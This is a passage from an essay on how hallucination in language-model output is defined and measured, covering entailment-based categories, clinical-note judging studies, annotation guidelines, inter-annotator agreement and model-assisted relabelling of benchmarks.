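| Stated | The clinic opened in Leeds in 1998 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Entailed | The clinic opened in the 1990s (not in the answer) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
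| Entailed with common knowledge | Leeds is in northern England | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Defeasibly inferred | Dr Osei directed the clinic for twelve years | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Merely plausible | By 2009 it was one of the busiest in the city | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Invented | It closed after she left | 0 of 5, so no test at all |

Every claim in the answer that the source entails is also stated there, so the first two rows have the same rate. The claim about northern England follows from the source only with one more fact, which can be found in any atlas.

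The source gives the year Dr Osei stopped directing the clinic but not the year she started, so the twelve-year figure depends on the assumption that she directed it from its opening. Even then, the figure is approximate, because the period could be anything from about eleven years (December 1998 to January 2010) to nearly thirteen (January 1998 to December 2010).

The claim about the busiest clinics has less support. The source mentions no other clinic for comparison, and 4,000 patients a year, about 16 per working day, may be a lot for a small specialist clinic but very little for a walk-in centre. Nothing in the source relates to the closure. Even "she" is an addition, since the source never gives Dr Osei's sex. Few evaluators would list that as a claim, though a fully literal evaluator should.

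Where to draw the line depends on the purpose. Someone checking the summary of a contract would probably want the second row. An assistant that refuses to do subtraction is of little use to someone who asks roughly how long Dr Osei ran the clinic. Readers can't interpret a published figure of "40%" or "80%" unless the evaluator also says where the line was drawn, because the same text produces both figures.

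### Hallucination as output that does not follow

The second row, entailment, has the clearest theory behind it. A entails B, written A ⊨ B, when B follows from A. Van Deemter explains in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) that Dušek and Kasner used this relation to check programs that turn structured data into sentences. In their analysis, a program hallucinates when its output does not follow from its input, and it omits information when the input does not follow from the output.

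Van Deemter tests the idea on a database entry that lists the type (restaurant), food (Italian) and price (low) of a restaurant x. He sorts possible outputs by asking both questions. When both answers are no, he also asks whether the input rules out the output.

| Output | Output follows from input? | Input follows from output? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
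| x is an Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Too weak |
| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Too strong |
| x is a veggie restaurant | No | No | Independent |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Contradictory |

Van Deemter's categories improve on the older definitions. Dušek and Kasner's definition does not distinguish the veggie restaurant from the Norwegian one, because each counts as a hallucination plus an omission. Ji and colleagues' "extrinsic hallucination" covers both veggie restaurants, although one of those outputs keeps everything in the database and the other drops the cuisine and the price. Van Deemter's categories also apply to numbers. If the input gives a temperature between 20 and 30 degrees and the output gives one between 25 and 35, the two are independent. He also separates outputs that are empty, such as "x is Italian or not", from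 outputs that contradict themselves, such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant".

However, the scheme puts all four disputed claims in the Aldmoor answer in one category. The claims about northern England, the twelve years, the busy clinic and the closure are each logically independent of the source. So is "The cat is on the mat", van Deemter's own example of a statement that his categories cannot separate from a relevant addition. He considers this limitation acceptable once people know about it. That may well be true for a restaurant database, but in open-domain text most of the difficult claims fall in this category.

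### Does entailment solve the problem?

A defender of the strict standard can reasonably reply that any claim that doesn't follow from the reference is a hallucination, and that no finer grading is needed. The rule is short, applies to every subject, and doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a claim is. Under this rule, unlike looser ones, adding text to the source can never remove support for a claim. If the first three sentences about the clinic entail a claim, those three plus fifty more still entail it.

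But even in the restaurant example, the strict rule depends on background knowledge. "Affordable" follows from a low price only if the evaluator has a rule connecting the two. Calling the restaurant Norwegian contradicts the database only if a restaurant can serve just one cuisine, and "veggie steak restaurant" contradicts itself only if steak has to be meat, though some restaurants sell cauliflower steaks. An evaluator who allowed no background knowledge would have to reject the first row of van Deemter's table. If some is allowed, someone has to decide whose background knowledge counts.

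A reader's comment under Reiter's essay *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives a medical example. A summary that calls a patient insulin-dependent is fine if the patient's record mentions type 1 diabetes, but it is a hallucination if the record mentions type 2 diabetes and nothing about insulin. An annotator who doesn't know the difference between the diseases can't tell these cases apart, and so can apply the entailment rule as carefully as a medically trained annotator and still reach the opposite verdict.

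The same comment lists inferences that seem too obvious to question, such as that a patient has a left and a right arm. That inference is defeasible because it holds only if nothing in the record contradicts it, though most people would call it common knowledge. The boundary between the third and fourth rows of the scale is therefore less firm than it looks in the table.

Readers with the same facts can still disagree about whether a vague description follows from them. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. Reiter reports a basketball summary that credited a team's "frontcourt" with most of the damage. Some readers called this a hallucination and others accepted it, because some take the word to mean three players and others two. He also asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". A checker could also read "wall-to-wall sunshine"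 literally and mark the figure of speech as unsupported by the weather data.

Entailment can be too lenient a test, as well as too strict or too vague. Reiter quotes a match report in which Marc Gasol "scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies" and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Every claim in the report is true, but the reader is left believing that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Van Deemter describes similar failures by omission. A weather forecast that leaves out an approaching hurricane contains no false sentence, yet people will reasonably conclude that none is coming. In another of his examples, taken from work on the logic of lying, a man boasts of his permanent position at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt.

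Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue as an error, even if it is literally true. This standard covers the statement about Thomas's 15 points, and it is closer to what people want from an assistant than literal truth is. But the verdict then depends on what a reader would conclude, and readers differ. A Grizzlies fan, for example, would not have been misled. Applying Reiter's standard therefore requires specifying the reader, just as judging entailment requires specifying the background knowledge.

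Entailment is hard to apply for a different reason when there is no source text. Van Deemter points out that a model writing an essay or answering a general question isn't expressing any particular input, so it is unclear what the output should follow from. If all the training data counted as the input, no statement could be a hallucination, because the data tend to contradict themselves and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Some logics tolerate contradictions, but van Deemter expects that using one would considerably complicate the idea of "following from". The alternative is to ask whether the essay is true, but he doubts that anyone can always settle that objectively for a political essay.

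In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, which van Deemter co-supervised, Calò had people and language models apply a logic-based framework to texts generated from data and from logical formulae. Such texts ought to suit the logical approach because they have an explicit input to compare against. Calò concludes that applying the framework is feasible but "not straightforward". The human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain, while the models showed promise. If people struggle with these texts, the entailment rule won't by itself produce consistent verdicts on free-form writing.

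### How probable must a conclusion be?

An evaluator who allows defeasible inference needs to know roughly how strong an inference must be. Van Deemter encountered this question in a pilot study of commercial advertisements, where generated texts included information that was missing from the input but could be inferred "with high probability". He asks whether such additions are hallucinations but does not answer.

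An evaluator could accept any claim that is at least, say, 90% likely given the source, but an answer with a perfect score could then still contain errors. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each exactly 90% likely and independent of the others. All ten pass, so the measured hallucination rate is 0%. On average, though, one of the ten will be false, and the chance that all of them are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

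A threshold also requires probabilities that nobody knows precisely. To estimate how likely it is that Dr Osei directed the clinic from its opening, an annotator would need to know how often a short notice that names a single director means the first one. A historian of the health service might have a rough idea. Most annotators would guess from what they happen to know about clinics, so their judgments would still depend on background knowledge.

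Adding text to a source can also remove defeasible support for a claim. If a fourth sentence reported that Dr Osei took over from another director in 2004, the claim about twelve years would no longer be a reasonable inference but a contradiction. An evaluator who reads only an extract may therefore accept a claim that the full document refutes. This is a significant risk for software that checks each claim against a few retrieved passages.

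Whether a claim counts as inference or invention may depend partly on its wording. "Dr Osei directed the clinic for twelve years" presents a guess as a fact, while "Dr Osei probably directed the clinic for about twelve years" fairly reports what the three sentences allow. A standard that compares the confidence of the wording with the strength of the evidence would accept the second claim and flag the first. Applying it would still require judgment, because a model could hedge everything and produce claims such as "The clinic may have closed after Dr Osei left", which are hard to fault but almost useless to the reader.

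### Doctors' notes under two standards

Clinical notes are supposed to contain inferences, so they show well how measurements of hallucination depend on where we draw the line between inference and invention. A SOAP note records what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination finds (objective), the doctor's assessment and the plan. The doctor may never say "peptic ulcer disease" during the visit, but the assessment should name it if that is the working diagnosis.

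Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, took 100 anonymised conversations between doctors and patients, had a language model write a SOAP note for each, and used a judge model to check the claims in the notes. They ran the check in two ways. They told the literal judge to mark as hallucinated anything the conversation did not directly state. The second judge also accepted medical equivalents and any reasonable inference a trained clinician would draw from the symptoms.

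One paper describes the boundary as a series of tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases, equivalent drug names and clinical inferences count as supported, while baseless additions and contradictions count as hallucinated. In the paper's examples, "likely" peptic ulcer disease is a fair inference from burning stomach pain and the use of antacids, but a family history of diabetes is an invention when the patient has reported no family history.

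The literal judge gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The second judge gave 9.1%, and human annotators gave 10.4%. The notes were the same in each case, so changing the standard cut the measured rate by almost three quarters.

One conversation shows where the difference came from. The patient describes burning pain after meals and at night, takes ibuprofen nearly every day, and mentions that his father had ulcers. The doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The literal judge rejected both diagnoses in the note, peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux disease. It also rejected the plan to avoid penicillin when treating any infection, although the patient had reported a penicillin allergy. The second judge accepted all three.

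The study makes a convincing case that a literal standard is wrong for this kind of document, but it is less informative about how much of the 35.2% was legitimate inference. The literal judge also rejected "nausea without emesis" when the patient had reported nausea and no vomiting, and "lisinopril" when the patient had used the brand name Zestril. These are differences of vocabulary, which belong in the top row of the scale. A judge that accepted synonyms but not inferences would have given a rate between the two published figures.

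Besides its new instructions, the second judge had access to a medical knowledge base drawn from sources such as SNOMED CT (a standard clinical vocabulary) and the ICD-10 classification of diseases. It could look for evidence in all four parts of the record, and its instructions made "hallucinated" the verdict of last resort. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore reflects the combined effect of all these changes. The closeness of 9.1% to 10.4% also doesn't establish that the judge and the human annotators rejected the same claims. On 100 claims, one could reject nine and the other ten, with none in common.

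The looser judge may also accept too much. Vachhani and colleagues argue that it remains strict about real fabrications, and their breakdown of this case lists two that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the note they print for the patient. That note does contain subtler additions. For example, it calls him a 54-year-old, though the conversation never gives his age. The age may have come from his chart, or the researchers may have removed it from the conversation when they anonymised the text.

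The note also gives him a "15 pack-year" smoking history, though he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right if he smoked a pack a day and twice too high if he smoked half a pack. The second judge had instructions to accept translations into medical language, and this looks like one, but it adds a quantity that nobody mentioned. The note also lists "Peptic ulcer disease" while the doctor was still waiting for tests, omitting the "likely" that appears in the researchers' own example of a fair inference.

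Errors like these also differ in how much they matter, and a single rate does not show this. In Reiter's example, a summary that wrongly reports a patient as vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. He concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be better if fewer of them are harmful. A hospital choosing a system would probably care more about a wrong dose than about several harmless additions, whether those were inferred or invented.

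### An attempt to write the line down

People often disagree about whether an output is supported, even when it is short. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a public hallucination-detection competition, annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the items. A written rule about inference might reduce this disagreement. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) published the rule they gave their annotators.

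Their dataset contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five models that process both images and text wrote 18,400 of the answers. People wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes, and many of these were translated from one language into the others. Annotators marked the words in each answer that the image did not support. The answers are checked against the image, as they are against the three sentences in the Aldmoor clinic example, and the same problem arises because a good description of a photograph nearly always involves some inference.

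The guide tells annotators to mark an answer where it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the image. New factual information that the image cannot confirm generally counts as a hallucination, while a plausible visual inference does not. The examples do most of the work:

- "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach.
- "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background.
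- "The man is a teacher" is a hallucination unless the image makes it very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class.
- "This restaurant serves Mexican food" is a hallucination if neither the food nor anything else in the picture indicates the cuisine.
- "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the man looks sad and the picture also shows, say, a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

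Under the rule, annotators must find something visible that makes the conclusion likely, but they don't need proof. They can infer Paris from the Eiffel Tower even though Las Vegas has a replica, and they can infer that a man with a box and a termination notice is sad about losing his job even though he might be sad about something else. This puts the line between defeasible inference and mere plausibility on the scale, which seems sensible. The examples make the rule much easier to apply than an instruction to mark unsupported content.

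Under this rule, the twelve-year claim in the Aldmoor answer would probably pass, because the two dates are visible evidence for it. The claim that Leeds is in northern England adds an outside fact, which annotators should mark in most cases under the guide. A practical rule can therefore accept a looser kind of support while rejecting a stricter one. On this reading, an annotator would reject three of the five claims, or 60%. An evaluator who allows common knowledge but no defeasible inference would reject the same share but not the same three claims, so identical rates don't show that two evaluators agree.

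Under the guide, annotators should also leave hedges such as "it looks like" unmarked but still check the claim that follows. In "It looks like the man is a teacher", they would presumably still mark "teacher" if the image gave no sign of his job. This prevents a model from avoiding marks by hedging everything, but it treats an honest guess in the same way as a false assertion.

The guide gives examples but no threshold, so annotators decide how much evidence is enough. The study also uses two definitions of hallucination. The human guide defines it as information that the image does not support, but Mickus and colleagues chose some of the answers for annotation using a judge model whose instructions define it as information that contradicts the image. A photo of an ordinary beach, for example, doesn't contradict the claim that the beach is in Thailand, but doesn't support it either. The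 judge's detailed categories do include things absent from the image, so the practical difference may be small.

Few studies allow this kind of comparison. Calò also surveyed how researchers run human evaluations of hallucination and found that they often don't publish their annotation guidelines. Without the guidelines, a reader cannot tell which row of the scale a published rate refers to.

### When nobody can tell

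An annotator with only two verdicts has to call an unsupported claim either acceptable or hallucinated. Mickus and colleagues count claims that annotators cannot verify from the image as hallucinations, and Zhang and colleagues do the same for unverifiable factual claims in general. A third verdict, "unverifiable", keeps such claims separate, as "unknown" does in Liu and colleagues' definition.

With three verdicts and strict entailment, the Aldmoor answer has one supported claim, four unverifiable claims and no contradicted claims at all. The source never rules out that the clinic closed. The hallucination rate is then 80% if unverifiable claims count as hallucinations and 0% if only contradictions do. More generally,

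contradicted ÷ all claims ≤ hallucination rate ≤ (contradicted + unverifiable) ÷ all claims

Publishing both ends of the range is more honest than choosing one without saying so. A wide range also means the reference contained too little information to settle much.

Whether a claim is unverifiable depends on the available evidence, so the verdict can change as the evidence improves. Patient numbers for the other clinics in Leeds could show whether this one was among the busiest, and a public register could show whether it closed. Such records would not settle a claim about a restaurant's "amazing atmosphere". In van Deemter's study of advertisements, annotators were told to ignore such remarks because a customer who complained would find it hard to prove them false in court.

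Van Deemter recognises that this means asking whether a text is true instead of whether it follows from its input. The boundary is also hard to draw. An earlier version of the paper used a different example, "a family-friendly atmosphere". A parent who arrived to find no high chairs and a sign barring children could reasonably argue that this description was false.

Two claims that are unverifiable on their own can also contradict each other, which means at least one is wrong. Reiter mentions a medical summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". Without the patient's records, nobody can say which statement is wrong, so an evaluator who judged them separately would have to call both unverifiable. Evaluators who label each claim true, false or unverifiable will miss this kind of error unless they also check the claims against each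 other.

An annotator in a hurry may mark a claim "unverifiable" that ten minutes of searching would have settled, and a model that writes vaguely will get more "unverifiable" verdicts and fewer "false" ones. The share of unverifiable claims therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports where the annotators looked and for how long.

### Unsupported on purpose

Someone who asks for a new product or research idea wants something that no source contains yet, so calling every such answer a hallucination would be absurd. A few researchers have therefore tried to separate useful invention from error. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark for both the "intelligence" and the defectiveness of hallucinations.

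Originality and support are separate matters, since an original claim can still be easy to check. Judging either also requires a reference. An idea may look novel only because the comparison set lacks it, and a claim that nobody can verify today may be testable next year.

An idea is also different from a claim. If a model generates a proposal for a clinic that treats patients on canal boats, the proposal makes no claim about the world, so there is nothing to mark false under Liu and colleagues' definition. If the output also includes the claim that Leeds already has such a clinic, a reader can check it, and it is false if the clinic doesn't exist, however novel the idea is.

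## How far human annotators agree

Researchers usually test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with human ones. They also need human verdicts to correct a hallucination rate for the judge's mistakes. If two people read the same article and summary and reach opposite conclusions, a judge that agrees with one will disagree with the other. Comparing a judge with human labels is therefore less informative when those labels are unreliable.

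### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of claims on which two annotators give the same verdict. That share can be high even if neither has read the text. Two people who each mark 10% of claims as hallucinated at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave most claims unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 claims, each judged by annotators A and B.

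| | Few hallucinations | Many hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark as hallucinated | 10 | 40 |
| Only A marks | 10 | 10 |
| Only B marks | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks | 70 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The annotators disagree on 20 claims in each set, but kappa is much lower in the first set, where hallucinations are rarer. B confirmed only 10 of the 20 claims that A marked as hallucinations in that set, compared with 40 of 50 in the second. Kappa can therefore fall as models improve, even if the annotators disagree on no more claims than before.

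Researchers often use words to describe ranges of kappa. *HalluVerse25* (2025) calls values from 0.60 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "perfect". "Perfect" is generous, because at a kappa of 0.80, with equal numbers of good and bad claims, annotators still disagree on one claim in ten.

Agreement depends heavily on the task. Two native speakers per language checked the *HalluVerse25* data, and their kappas ranged from 0.72 for Arabic to 0.81 for Turkish. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a similar dataset, kappas ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. The annotators in both projects were trained and saw each original text beside an edited version meant to contain a hallucination, so they knew roughly where to look.

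Untrained annotators without that help do far worse. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid crowd workers to judge whether 400 short texts were consistent with their sources, with three workers per text. The workers agreed 60.5% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 57%. Their kappa was 0.07, using Fleiss's version of the measure, which allows more than two annotators. Two of the researchers labelled 222 harder cases and reached a kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. The higher figure measures how well they could settle disputes, since their judgments were no longer independent.

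### What published evaluations report

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues surveyed human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. They searched 12,418 papers from language-technology conferences and journals, read the 150 that seemed most relevant, and kept 61, which describe 64 separate evaluations. Almost half of these evaluations concern summaries.

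Five evaluations did not define hallucination. Most of the others compared a text with its input. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and eleven did not make clear what the annotators had checked the text against. Some definitions were hard to apply, such as a two-point scale that gave the worse score "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this".

The researchers described their guidelines in 46 of the 64 evaluations but gave examples in only six. That is a serious gap, because Mickus and colleagues' guide relied mostly on examples. The researchers reported quality control, such as a pilot study or annotator training, for only 22 evaluations.

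Twenty-seven evaluations reported no agreement figures. Schmidtová and colleagues rated agreement in the rest as high in 20 cases, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that researchers who find low agreement tend not to publish it, perhaps because reviewers might reject the paper. They argue that a low figure is worth publishing, since it may reflect an ambiguous task rather than poor work. Their own survey also lacks an agreement figure. One person read each paper, although two of the team later rechecked every entry.

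The survey contains little direct evidence about open-domain text because few of the papers used outside knowledge. Annotators of such text have to find the evidence as well as interpret it, so they are unlikely to agree more often than annotators who are given the evidence.

### When models judge first

If human labels are unreliable, a model's correct answers may be scored as errors. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two sets of news summaries that already had human labels, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each summary with its article, explain their verdict and quote the first unsupported phrase they found. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the case and chose a final label.

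The numbers of overturned labels below come from adding up the published breakdown of cases.

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed labels reviewed | 41 of 41 | 100 of 242 |
| Original labels overturned | 22 (54%) | 78 (78%) |
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy | 86.0% → 90.2% | 88.7% → about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy | 87.7% → 96.2% | 86.9% → about 90.7% |

The later SummEval accuracies are estimates because nobody reviewed the other 142 disputed cases. Atasoy and colleagues assumed that these cases would follow the pattern of the first 100, but under that assumption the breakdown implies larger gains, nearly six points for GPT-5 Mini and nearly eleven for Gemini. The QAGS-C results are more reliable because they involve no such estimate.

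Most of the overturned labels had been too lenient. SummEval counts a summary as free of hallucination only if all three experts gave it five out of five for consistency with the article. The reviewers still found a hallucination in 56 of the summaries that had passed this test. Either three experts had missed the same error, or the reviewers were applying a stricter standard. The study can't show which, because the reviewers relied on their own ideas of what counts as a hallucination.

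### Do a model's reasons sway people?

The reviewers saw the original label, both models' explanations and the quoted phrases before they decided. They worked without seeing each other's verdicts, but Atasoy and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the same cases without the models' output. When discussion failed to settle a case, a majority vote of five labels decided it, and two of those labels came from the models under test.

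The results are what one would expect if the models' explanations had influenced the reviewers. The reviewers agreed with a model 92% of the time when it reported a hallucination that the original label had not recorded, but only 44% of the time when it found no hallucination in a summary that the original label had marked as hallucinated. Quoting a phrase makes a real error easy to confirm, but it can also make a harmless phrase look suspicious. Atasoy and colleagues accept that the explanations may have affected the verdicts.

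Seeing a model's suggestions can strongly affect which labels annotators choose, as an experiment on a different task shows. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, and showed GPT-4's suggested labels to some of them. In the main comparison, a majority of annotators working without suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Among those who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

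Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against two sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in the text. The suggestions did not make people noticeably less attentive, since the failure rate on basic comprehension questions did not change significantly. Suggestions also tend to raise agreement between annotators, because everyone sees the same ones. A high kappa among people who have seen a model's suggestions is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions are right.

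The effect may have been smaller on Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers, because the participants who chose themes were crowd workers doing a more subjective task than checking a summary. Nahum and colleagues included the control that the later study lacked. They had GPT-4 and three other models relabel 640 examples from four datasets. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, in shuffled order and without seeing the verdict or the label.

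They still found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In a set drawn from the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, 16.9% were wrong. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and a smaller specialised model fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Models can therefore help find labelling errors without influencing the people who check them.

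The size of the effect is less certain. The published percentages imply that Nahum and colleagues' experts overturned about 46% of the disputed labels, compared with 54% and 78% in the later study. Some of that difference may be because the reviewers saw the models' reasons, but the later study also used newer models and different datasets.

Both studies are also limited because people reviewed only the disputed cases. If a model and the original label make the same mistake, nobody reviews it, and the model's answer counts as correct. In Nahum and colleagues' design, corrections can only raise the measured accuracy of the combined models. Reviewing a random sample of the undisputed labels as well would show roughly how many shared mistakes remain.

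An easy way to reduce the influence of a model's reasons is to have annotators record their own answers before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' attributes from their writing, used this order. The model's answers still helped annotators notice things they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which they had failed to label as a sign of vegetarianism. Researchers can also report the verdicts from before and after annotators see the model's answer, and the difference directly measures how far the model changed their minds.

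### What experts overlook

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists, rather than crowd workers, judging answers about their own papers. The researchers first worked with three scientists on 68 questions and answers, and sorted the errors into 20 patterns. They then asked ten other scientists to write twelve questions each about three papers they had written. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model with access to passages from the papers, wrote the answers.

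Each scientist first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with an inventory, a list of questions about particular kinds of error. The counts below show how many of the ten scientists reported each kind of error at each stage.

| Error | Unprompted | With the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Getting basic details wrong | 8 | 2 |
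| Inventing page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing citation details | 1 | 8 |

Without help, the scientists were good at noticing when an answer misrepresented their work, but all but one overlooked invented authors, dates and journal names. The exception had seen a mistake in their own name. With the inventory, eight reported such errors, although the discussion of the results names only five of them. The scientists knew enough to spot a false citation to work in their own field, but they had been reading for the science and hadn't checked the references.

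The inventory always came second, so some of the improvement may come from rereading. A group that read the answers twice without the inventory would have separated the two effects. But the improvement for citations was much larger than for most other errors, which suggests that the specific question about them mattered. Mixtral-8x7B is also far weaker than current models, so its error rates can't be used to estimate theirs. The gaps in what the scientists checked are more likely to recur with current models.

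Annotators still needed expertise to catch other errors. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and coherently explained the wrong concept. BVI here stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of noise with different physics. An annotator with an inventory may know to check abbreviations, but someone outside the field might still accept the wrong expansion.

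### The case for benchmarks built by experts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that experts should help build a benchmark from the start instead of reviewing it at the end, because people outside a field do not know which questions matter or what a good answer looks like. They also want benchmarks to be open, so that anyone can inspect the questions and repeat the tests. They define hallucination as any unqualified statement that a competent human expert judges incoherent, false or unverified.

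One study used 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant and a physician wrote the reference answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote competing ones, and software gave every answer a set of hallucination scores. The physician's answers scored worse than the model's. One reason is that he made many factual claims without citing sources, and when the researchers pressed him for a source, he said "med school". Doctors normally don't cite sources when they talk to patients.

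The example makes a good case against those scores, which penalised a doctor for answering the way doctors talk. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because an expert had already supplied the medical answers and the scores would have been just as misleading if he had written the questions too. The study's more useful lesson is that experts would have to help design the scoring.

The main objection to expert benchmarks is their cost. Norman and colleagues put expert advice in medicine, law or science at several hundred dollars an hour, and knowledge of one field rarely transfers even to neighbouring fields. If three experts each spent five minutes on each of 1,000 claims at $300 an hour, the labels for a single subject would cost $75,000. Nahum and colleagues estimate that labelling by language models is 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human labelling.

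Norman and colleagues reply that such sums are tiny next to the cost of training a model. They argue that a model soon becomes obsolete, while a set of expert answers can test many generations of models and be used by any number of teams. This is persuasive for stable subjects such as anatomy, but election rules and treatment guidelines change, so someone has to keep paying to update those answers. Published questions may also end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen the answers.

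Expert benchmarks also don't settle what to do when experts disagree. If one competent physician accepts a statement and another considers it unverified, Norman and colleagues' definition gives contradictory answers about whether it is a hallucination.

### Three reasons for disagreement

A disagreement between two annotators lowers kappa by the same amount whether it comes from carelessness, a difference in judgement or a lack of expertise. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether there was enough evidence for the Aldmoor answer's claim that Dr Osei directed the clinic for twelve years. One may have skipped the sentence about her directing it until 2010, or both may have read and understood everything but disagree about whether it is fair to assume that she started when the clinic opened. In a medical text, one may not know that type 1 diabetes requires insulin.

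Asking annotators for their reasons helps tell these cases apart. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, and explain each label. The annotators later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, was a valid reason for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the reason for it is invalid, and differing labels with valid reasons as legitimate variation. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, the second round came two months after the first and the annotators did not know whose explanations they were judging. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason has probably corrected a slip. If they stand by it while the others reject it, they may have a different standard or a persistent misunderstanding,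 and another reader has to examine the explanation to find out which.

Better instructions can reduce carelessness, as the citation errors suggest. They help with missing expertise only when the annotator can look up the relevant fact. Otherwise, researchers need a different annotator. Instructions can also settle some disagreements about inference by specifying how far a claim can go beyond what is stated before it counts as invented.

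Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, wrote such a rule for outside knowledge. One of their examples is a summary that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The article says only that he collected his sixth green jacket, which a golf fan knows is the prize for winning the Masters. Ding and colleagues give a sentence like this its own label, "Out-Dependent", when

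D ⊭ s, and (E ∪ D) ⊨ s

One label covers summary sentences that the source document does not entail on its own but does entail when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators must link to a reliable source for that knowledge, so they no longer have to decide whether a typical reader would have it. Averaged across models, about 9% of the sentences in the collection of machine summaries received this label. Forcing annotators to call those sentences either faithful or hallucinated would have invited disagreement over each one.

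Under the rule, annotators would label the claim that Leeds is in northern England "Out-Dependent". They would label the figure of twelve years "Fabricated", unless a search found the date of Dr Osei's appointment, because the source does not strictly entail the figure even with general knowledge. Annotators who follow the rule should agree on this label, but their agreement would not show that the inference was unreasonable. Kappa can be high because a rule settles a question on which careful readers would otherwise disagree.

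Annotators sometimes disagree even with a clear rule, because a sentence can have two readings. Ding and colleagues quote a summary that says a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the sentence is accurate only if "in 2007" applies to the protests. They label such cases "Ambiguous" and record the verdict for each reading.

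When careful, qualified annotators still disagree, reporting the spread of their verdicts keeps information that a single label would lose. The table shows how five hypothetical annotators might judge the Aldmoor answer.

| Claim | Annotators who mark it as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| The clinic opened in Leeds in 1998 | 0 of 5 |
| Leeds is in northern England | 1 of 5 |
| Dr Osei directed the clinic for twelve years | 2 of 5 |
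| By 2009 it was one of the busiest in the city | 4 of 5 |
| It closed after she left | 5 of 5 |

By majority vote, two of the five claims are hallucinated, or 40%. If one annotator's mark is enough, as in SummEval's rule, the rate is 80%. The rates differ because the annotators are unanimous only on the claims about the opening and the closure.

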